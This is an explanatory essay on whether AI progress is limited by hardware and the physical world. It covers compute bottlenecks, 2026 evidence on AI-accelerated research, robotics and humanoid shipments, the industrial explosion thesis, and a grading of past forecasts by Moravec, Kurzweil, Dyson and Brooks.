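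Ho asks why nobody has found such methods yet if they are easy to find. He admits that large numbers of very capable AIs might succeed where people haven't. He also notes that AI improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If AIs could keep producing better data and training exercises, software might advance further on the same chips than the transformer results suggest.

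The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives a similar event about a 15% chance.

More historical data can't easily settle the question, because software and hardware have nearly always improved together. Ho and Whitfill would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. They would also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few companies can afford the largest tests.

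Time could also be a bottleneck. Some discoveries must come in sequence, and even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for a training run to finish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for some wasted effort when many researchers work at once. It also separates two effects of better software, which lets each chip run more AI researchers and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether such shortages would stop an intelligence explosion.

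### Signs of feedback in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI had already begun to accelerate its own development. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. The returns to research, which they put at about 1.
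2. The proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points that AI gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5.

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. A gain of 15% per point would have required roughly a ninefold increase.

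This conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it seem. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software improves threefold a year. If Ho's tenfold figure is right and everything else stays the same, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But they also think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. A twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, would be only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. They also expect that the benefit per point is rising, so a calculation based on the past 16 points may understate the benefit of the next few.

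Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might later weaken. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second stage eventually needed no compute, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when the remaining work is in areas it can't improve.

Reports from the companies show that AI contributes a lot to research, but not how much faster research is going. Anthropic says that the code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A discussion of a LessWrong post by Kwa, a METR researcher, shows why this figure is hard to interpret. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even instantaneous coding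 would then only double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise means that the other work was a less strict bottleneck than this, or that much of the extra code adds little.

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues but does not rule out a smaller speed-up. Outsiders also have trouble checking such statements. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

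METR made its own assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment, METR's estimate of the acceleration was subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Spending, power and chips

AI companies are buying more chips than ever, which they might not do if software could easily replace hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

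Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of about two million Nvidia H100 chips, twice the previous quarter's total. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than computing power, rising 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections.

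The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Running at full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of global electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

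These figures show that buying hardware is profitable, but not that progress would stop without it. A company buys chips as long as the next one earns more than it costs, whether chips are indispensable to research or merely useful. Many of the chips are also used to serve customers, not for research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, which would justify buying a great deal of hardware even if software research needed none.

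Revenue also creates a slower feedback loop through the physical world. Better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips make AI better. Progress could therefore accelerate even if r for software alone is below 1, but people, and perhaps eventually robots, would have to build the factories and power stations. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

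Those delays are better evidence of a physical limit than the spending, because they show that money can't always buy hardware quickly. But they limit AI progress only to the extent that better software can't compensate. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute, although it may have learned partly from other companies' models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to find out how much software can make up for hardware.

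Companies could provide more evidence by publishing how they divide their research budgets. As AI labour becomes cheap, the share spent on experiments should rise if experiments are the bottleneck and fall if AI researchers can replace them. This follows from the worked example, where compute's share of the value of research starts at 50% for every elasticity. After labour rises 1,000-fold, compute's share is 99.9% at σ = 0.5, still 50% at σ = 1, and 3% at σ = 2.

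OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Neither figure shows how much compute still goes to experiments, so outsiders can't yet tell whether that share is rising or falling.

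## Progress on digital tasks compared with physical ones

AI has advanced quickly on tasks done entirely on a computer, but more slowly and less evenly on physical tasks, such as farming, building, nursing and most laboratory science. A lasting gap would support the physical-machine thesis much more than a delay of a few years would.

### Mathematics problems and software tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. It had 50 problems when it appeared in July 2025, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The second score comes from a revised test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. But even if 42% of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver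 would have scored about 58%, so the corrections explain little of the rise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of its problems, though Epoch AI keeps some private as a check.

METR measures something closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model fails half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it doubled about every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20% but added only about a week to the doubling time. In spring 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks.

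A model with a 16-hour result can't necessarily do every two-day job. METR's tasks have clear goals, and failing half of them would be unacceptable in most jobs. Both series also cover work that a computer can score, which is the kind AI systems can practise most easily.

### Robots at home, in factories and on the road

Robots are harder to test because each attempt takes real time, somebody has to put the objects back afterwards, and laboratories use different machines, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Simulation avoids these problems. In late 2025 a team led by Ilia Larchenko won the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a Stanford contest in which a simulated robot attempts 50 household tasks. Their system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Simulated robots don't wear out or drop a connection, so hardware faults can't explain the low score. But a low score can rise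 quickly. FrontierMath scores were even lower in July 2025, and fourteen months later almost all of its problems had been solved.

Most results for real robots in unfamiliar places come from the companies that develop them. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, it did almost as well in a new home as a robot trained in that home. This is good evidence that such skills can transfer to new homes. But the company chose the tasks and judged the results, and matching another robot is a lower standard than matching a person.

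Robots that repeat the same movements are already common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the total would double in about eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation, a trade body, expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026.

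Many factories could use far more robots of the kinds they can already buy. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea. If every country matched South Korea's ratio, the world would have seven times as many industrial robots without any advance in AI. The realistic increase is smaller, because South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, which suit robots particularly well.

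Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production of several types:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

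These figures measure the number of robots, not their capability, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's task lengths. They do show that the least common types of robot are growing fastest in number.

Driverless taxis are the best example of AI doing skilled physical work among the public. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. After this slow start, growth was rapid. By Waymo's own count, its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 400,000 in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. American regulators require Waymo to report crashes, which helps outsiders check its claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo staff also advise cars remotely in ambiguous situations.

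Driving requires a car to avoid touching objects, whereas most manual work, such as cooking or repairing machines, involves handling them correctly.

### What humanoid robots do

Humanoid robots matter to this dispute because they could, in principle, take over jobs designed for human bodies without anyone redesigning the workplace. Counting them is difficult. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, excluding consumer and military robots. The research company Omdia estimated 13,000, according to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and Denain and Rivière's figure is 16,000.

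Part of the problem is how to define a humanoid robot. The federation's definition doesn't require legs. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to counts that include wheeled models from its rival AgiBot, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Shipments are growing fast by any count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000 for the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. El Diario Web lists what Counterpoint found the robots were for:

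| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding and serving the public | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Factories and warehouses therefore took about 3,900 humanoids in six months. If ordinary industrial robots sold at the rate the federation forecasts for 2026, factories installed more than 300,000 of them in the same period, about 80 times as many.

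WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100 shipments in the same six months and put "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%. The apparent conflict with Counterpoint's figures may arise because the two firms classify the same robots differently. Renting out a robot to dance is a commercial use, and Counterpoint's categories other than data production and research add up to 70.3%.

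Humanoid sales are also weak evidence that the robots do useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's general secretary, told Reuters that carmakers were testing them in ones and tens, not hundreds. In China, many of the orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the government warned of a possible bubble. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figure of more than 16,000 further shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth came from places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, and Counterpoint still classed factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

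### Moravec's paradox and the sense of touch

Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills are more complicated, but they seem easy because they work without conscious effort. The paradox complicates Moravec's own forecast of life in cyberspace, which requires capable robots to come first.

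The rule of thumb that physical tasks are harder to automate than digital ones has large exceptions. Robotic arms have worked in factories for sixty years because each car body arrives in the same position. The difficulty seems to come more from variation in objects and places than from physical action itself.

Moravec's explanation also leaves out data. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text that people had already written for other reasons, but almost nobody had been recording the movements and forces of human hands. To collect training data for a robot, a person often guides it through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Three hundred demonstrations of 20 seconds each provide only 100 minutes of data, all from one activity.

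Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks companies are also collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he objects to plans by Tesla and Figure, another humanoid robot company, to train robots on videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel. The hairless skin of one human hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve endings. People who control a robot remotely to produce training data feel little or nothing of what it touches, and usually can't do much more with its fingers than open and close them. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that the resulting robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but not for fastening a button.

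Supporters of training on video reply that the same approach worked for speech, images and text, where learning from large amounts of data beat rules written by experts. Brooks answers that engineers had prepared those data in ways that suited human senses. Before training a speech recogniser, for example, engineers divide the microphone signal into short overlapping pieces and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone companies developed to preserve what listeners need. There is no comparable tradition of recording and compressing touch.

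Brooks has designed robots for decades, and the history he describes supports his view. The most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers that open and close, a design already in use in the 1960s. He says no one has produced jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He calls the idea that humanoids will soon do everything people can "pure fantasy thinking" (quoted in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, which is a reason to check his claims but not to reject them.

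Figure replies that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from ordinary video of people. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence's robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that software has often compensated for limited hardware in robotics. They add that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require a fully dexterous hand. Even if Brooks is right about buttons, he may underestimate how much work robots can do without being able to fasten them.

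His argument also resembles an earlier one that failed. He admits that nearly everyone expected a program to need experience of the world before it could use language well, and that language models turned out not to need it. They succeeded because text already contained most of the necessary information. We don't yet know whether video contains most of the information needed to control a robot's hand. Researchers could test this by training two identical robots on the same tasks, one with touch data and one without, then testing both on unfamiliar objects. If the gap in performance shrank as the amount of video grew, Figure's bet would look much better.

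Companies are trying to fill the gap in the data. If half the humanoids that Counterpoint lists under data production and research each recorded 2,000 hours a year, together they would record about 6 million. Those recordings could include forces and touch, but only if the robots had good sensors.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a separate argument by Brooks about cost. Chips became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking them, but robots can't shrink in the same way if they have to be strong enough to lift heavy boxes. Brooks thinks today's robots may be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to a quarter of what it is now. Quadruped robots show that prices can fall further for other reasons. Chinese manufacturers sell them for less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges, with the cheapest at about $1,600, although the products differ and the cheap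 ones are not made for heavy work. Brooks is right that robots won't follow the price curve of chips, but size is only one of the things that affect their cost.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory biology falls between digital and physical work. Planning an experiment mostly requires knowledge, which language models have, while carrying it out requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to that knowledge was enough for novices to do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Neither group was taught how to do the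 tasks.

On the main measure, completion of the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could plausibly account for the difference. The AI group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

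The result fits Kevin Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", but participants' lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of knowledge that a better model might not make. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one.

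So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than half the time. The trial also provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026, or about experts, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice. It also did not test automated laboratories, where machines do the pipetting. Such a laboratory would remove the problem of untrained hands but would still carry out a wrong design.

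### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to overcome the shortage of capable machines by organising their production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, argue that rapid growth in physical industry will follow an explosion in AI's own abilities, but more slowly. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers.
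2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines assemble products from the atomic scale up.

The first stage needs no new robots. AI would tell each worker what to do next, as an expert supervisor might. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as well run, and that about twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 12, which the essay rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years.

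That estimate relies heavily on guesses about how much better the best workers and companies are than average ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* relayed the objection that the estimate could be far too low if the best workers are many times better than the rest. The biology trial is weak evidence in the other direction. Its novices could get expert-level advice on request and became perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but they had to know what to ask, and nobody was directing them.

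In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots and factories to double about once a year at first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour were free. For example, if factories worth $100 million produce $100 million of goods a year, and all the goods are parts for new factories, the economy doubles in a year. If people consume a third of the goods, it grows by 67% a year and takes about 16 months to double.

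Doubling could also speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper and quicker methods as they produce more. A million robots would need 13 doublings to exceed eight billion, which would take 13 years at one year each. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take seven and a half years.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set. Such a rate couldn't last long, because a million 100-kilogram robots doubling weekly for a year would end up with six times the mass of the Moon. For the third stage, the fastest-growing organisms offer a guide to what tiny machines might achieve. A reader of the essay objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But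 the comparison may also be too generous, since bacteria multiply at full speed only while surrounded by food.

The start of the process is easier to estimate than its top speed. Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and everyone wanted them. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other machines used them. Robots with the dexterous hands that Brooks says they need would be even harder to produce. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of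 reducers per robot.

Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so 10 million robots would equal about 0.3% of them. The forecast assumes that ordinary engineers run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots, so it describes the years before an industrial explosion could begin. Production during the Second World War suggests that money and urgency would shorten the delay but not remove it. Annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

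### A limit or a delay

Human hands are dexterous, so no law of physics prevents a machine from being dexterous too. The gap in ability is therefore probably temporary, but nobody can reliably estimate how long it will last. Driverless cars took more than a decade to reach paying passengers and then spread quickly. Household robots could follow the same course, or improve faster because AI now helps write their software. They could also take longer, if Brooks is right that the necessary data on touch don't yet exist.

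The gap in copying speed will last longer, because somebody has to build every robot. If manufacturers produced 10 million capable humanoids in one year and doubled their output every year after that, they would need seven years to make the first billion. During those years, programs that had surpassed people at every digital task would still depend on them for most physical work, which is why Davidson and Hadshar begin with AI directing people.

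Employers can automate physical work sooner by changing the work instead of the robot. Brooks describes how shippers adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups can grip it quickly, so warehouse robots didn't need fingers. This approach suits any place where one company controls what arrives and where it goes, but it is much less useful in plumbing or nursing, where workers have to deal with the pipes or patients they find.

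## What each side predicted and predicts now

Hans Moravec expected that by 2010 general-purpose robots would fit into buildings designed for people. If his forecasts had come true, employers would have less reason to redesign their workplaces. Kurzweil, Brooks and both Dysons also made predictions that are now old enough to check, though some are too vague to judge.

### Moravec's four generations of robots

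Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, predicted four generations of robots, ten years apart. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, kept the dates and added the computing power that each generation would need, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

| Generation | Computing power | New ability | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | Getting around and handling most everyday objects | Missed |
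| Second, 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | Learning from its own successes and failures | Missed as a product, though laboratory robots do it |
| Third, 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS (primate) | Rehearsing a task in simulation before doing it | Open |
| Fourth, 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS (human) | Reasoning | Open |

Moravec thought first-generation robots might cook gourmet meals, weed lawns and tune up cars, given the right program for each job. Robots have since tidied some unfamiliar kitchens, but no single machine does that range of jobs. He also wrote that second-generation robots "may become the largest industry on earth", but they did not.

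He based the schedule on computing power. After comparing the human retina with computer-vision programs, he estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match a retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. A desktop computer of 1991 managed about a million. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so the remaining factor of ten million would take:

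20 × 7 ÷ 3 = 47 years

That gives 2038, near the end of his fourth generation. The hardware came sooner, in 2025, when Nvidia released Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on four-bit numbers. Those operations are much simpler than the ones Moravec had in mind, but even if a hundred of them equaled one of his, the computer would have twice the power he thought a brain needed. Robots still lacked human abilities after its release, so something besides computing power must be holding them back.

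Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected robots to master seeing and moving first, and reasoning programs to be added in the 2030s, using the robots' simulations of the world. Instead, language models learned from text and now solve research-level mathematics problems, while household robots remain unreliable. His own paradox, that reasoning is easier for machines than perception, pointed to this outcome.

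By April 2000 his predicted dates had moved later. In a talk at Stanford, which organism.earth has transcribed, he said that the first universal robots might appear "as soon as 2010", the end of his original range. He also now equated 1,000 MIPS with the brainpower of a guppy rather than a reptile.

Moravec's forecast about robot vacuum cleaners in that talk was much more accurate. He predicted that before 2010 people would buy one that mapped the house, cleaned when nobody was home and emptied itself at a docking station. iRobot launched a simple Roomba in 2002, a version that made maps in 2015 and one that emptied itself in 2018, so the product he described arrived about eight years later than he predicted. He expected vacuum cleaners with arms to come next, and the Chinese company Roborock began selling one in 2025.

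### Kurzweil's dates for minds and virtual worlds

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 performed roughly 1.3 × 10¹³ standard operations per second. That exceeded Moravec's estimate for a brain but fell short of Kurzweil's by a factor of 1,500. The prediction therefore failed by Kurzweil's own estimate, though it would count as correct if Moravec's is right.

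At Stanford, Kurzweil went further, saying that by 2050 $1,000 would buy at least the combined power of all human brains, according to Craig Kaplan's unofficial notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Using his own estimate for one brain, eight billion people's brains would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 performs about 5.6 × 10¹³, so computing power per dollar would have to double about 41 times in 24 years, or once every seven months. By the same measure, it has recently doubled about every three years, though faster for low-precision calculations.

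Kurzweil's most precise forecast is a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it was human, before the end of 2029. The rules give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. The bet is still open. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about machines that converse, but that would not be evidence about machines that act on matter.

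Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality were less accurate. In a 2005 TED talk he said that "computers will disappear" by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina to provide full immersion. The first claim is too vague to judge, and the second was wrong, since people still use headsets for virtual reality. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected tiny robots in the brain to provide better immersion by the 2030s. His most digital prediction therefore depends on an industry that can make microscopic machines and install them safely.

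### Home biotechnology and intelligence in the network

Freeman Dyson predicted in 2007 that "the domestication of biotechnology will dominate our lives" for the next fifty years at least as much as computers had dominated the previous fifty. Nineteen years later, hobbyists can order kits for editing the genes of bacteria, and since 2024 American gardeners have been able to buy a petunia that glows in the dark, though they don't design it themselves.

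Taken literally, Dyson's comparison with the computer puts his forecast roughly on schedule. Nineteen years into the computer's half-century was 1976, when home computers were mostly kits and circuit boards for hobbyists. But he gave no intermediate dates, and a hobby doesn't always grow into an industry, so his forecast stays open until 2057.

George Dyson's expectations from 1997 are too vague to grade, because none of the three descriptions below includes a date or a test. Los Angeles Times' *Evolutionary Idea*, a review of *Darwin Among the Machines*, says he argues that networked computers already form a kind of intelligent life, evolving in ways people may never understand. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, describes this life as an emerging global collective intelligence. The publisher's blurb for the 1998 British edition says digital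 creatures will "soon" surpass humans in speed, intelligence and longevity.

Dyson also warned against concluding that machines lack intelligence just because individual machines don't act intelligently. The warning is reasonable, since no single neuron is intelligent either, but it removes the most obvious way to prove him wrong. He later claimed in *AI That Evolves in the Wild* that people are building analog computers on a large scale but that "nobody's organizing it", and this claim has the same problem.

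In 1997, Dyson thought artificial intelligence would evolve on the internet, an idea Salon contrasted with the old hope that scientists would produce it in a laboratory. The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from companies that set out to build them, which counts against this part of his view. But much of those systems' knowledge came from text on the internet.

### How the Stanford panel divided

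Moravec and Kurzweil gave their Stanford forecasts on 1 April 2000, at a panel on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Both had published books in 1999 predicting that computers would surpass people during the coming century, according to Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online*. The organiser, cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, did not want another debate about whether machines could be conscious, according to an attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). He chose speakers who already took machine minds seriously, so the panel was not a fair sample of expert opinion.

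Even Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about the route to machine intelligence. Moravec said Kurzweil favoured studying the brain and copying it in a computer, whereas he himself expected intelligence to come from gradually better robots. So far neither route has produced the leading AI systems.

The computer scientist John Holland doubted that faster hardware would be enough. He thought software was taking far longer than 18 months to double in effectiveness. He also said a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess player, a point close to Moravec's paradox.

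John Koza, who used evolution to produce computer programs, measured the computing used in his experiments in "brain-seconds". He estimated that the brain has 10¹² connections, each able to act a thousand times a second, so one brain-second is 10¹⁵ operations. His evolved programs began to rival human work when he gave them between one and three brain-seconds of computing. That supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware, but only for problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically.

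The sharpest disagreement was about control. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons had required large budgets and rare materials, but the new technologies required mainly knowledge. Moravec agreed that people could develop these technologies on a small scale and concluded that nobody could stop their development. He argued that any company that improved a process slightly would grow at its rivals' expense. He expected society to develop defences, much as organisms evolved immune systems. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, added that if responsible people gave up the research, others would do it anyway.

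Joy's premise only partly fits today's AI. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of scarce chips, so governments have something physical to regulate. But once a company publishes the model's weights, they spread as easily as any other file.

Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that robots would replace humanity. His text of the talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (The Technium), argues that new species usually find new niches and seldom displace old ones. He expects people to build robots mostly for work they don't want to do. He doesn't say how much human work robots could take over before he would call it replacement, so his forecast will be hard to judge even in 2100.

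The astronomer Frank Drake gave the best example of software and machinery working together. He said the cost per pound of a large radio telescope had stayed about the same for years, roughly the price of hamburger, while electronics kept getting cheaper. Astronomers were therefore linking many small dishes by computer instead of building one big one, which reduced the need for heavy machinery but still required the dishes.

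### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, grades seven of the forecasts early and leaves 19 open. He thinks he has done well overall, and where he was wrong he was usually too optimistic.

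Most of the forecasts say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. For example, Brooks said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to go from ten to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, and for robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed. He says nobody has reliably demonstrated any of these care tasks.

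Forecasts of this kind are safer than they look, because Brooks will still have been right if parcel robots never arrive. He took more risk when he named a latest date, and his record on those forecasts is worse. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to be running more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused flights. He also predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a large area by 2031, and he admits that this forecast is in grave danger.

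Brooks also graded one of his forecasts generously. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks doesn't count it, because Waymo's staff advise the cars remotely and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Yet he accepts taxis with remote help when grading the 50-city forecast, and by that standard his 2032 forecast was wrong by eight years.

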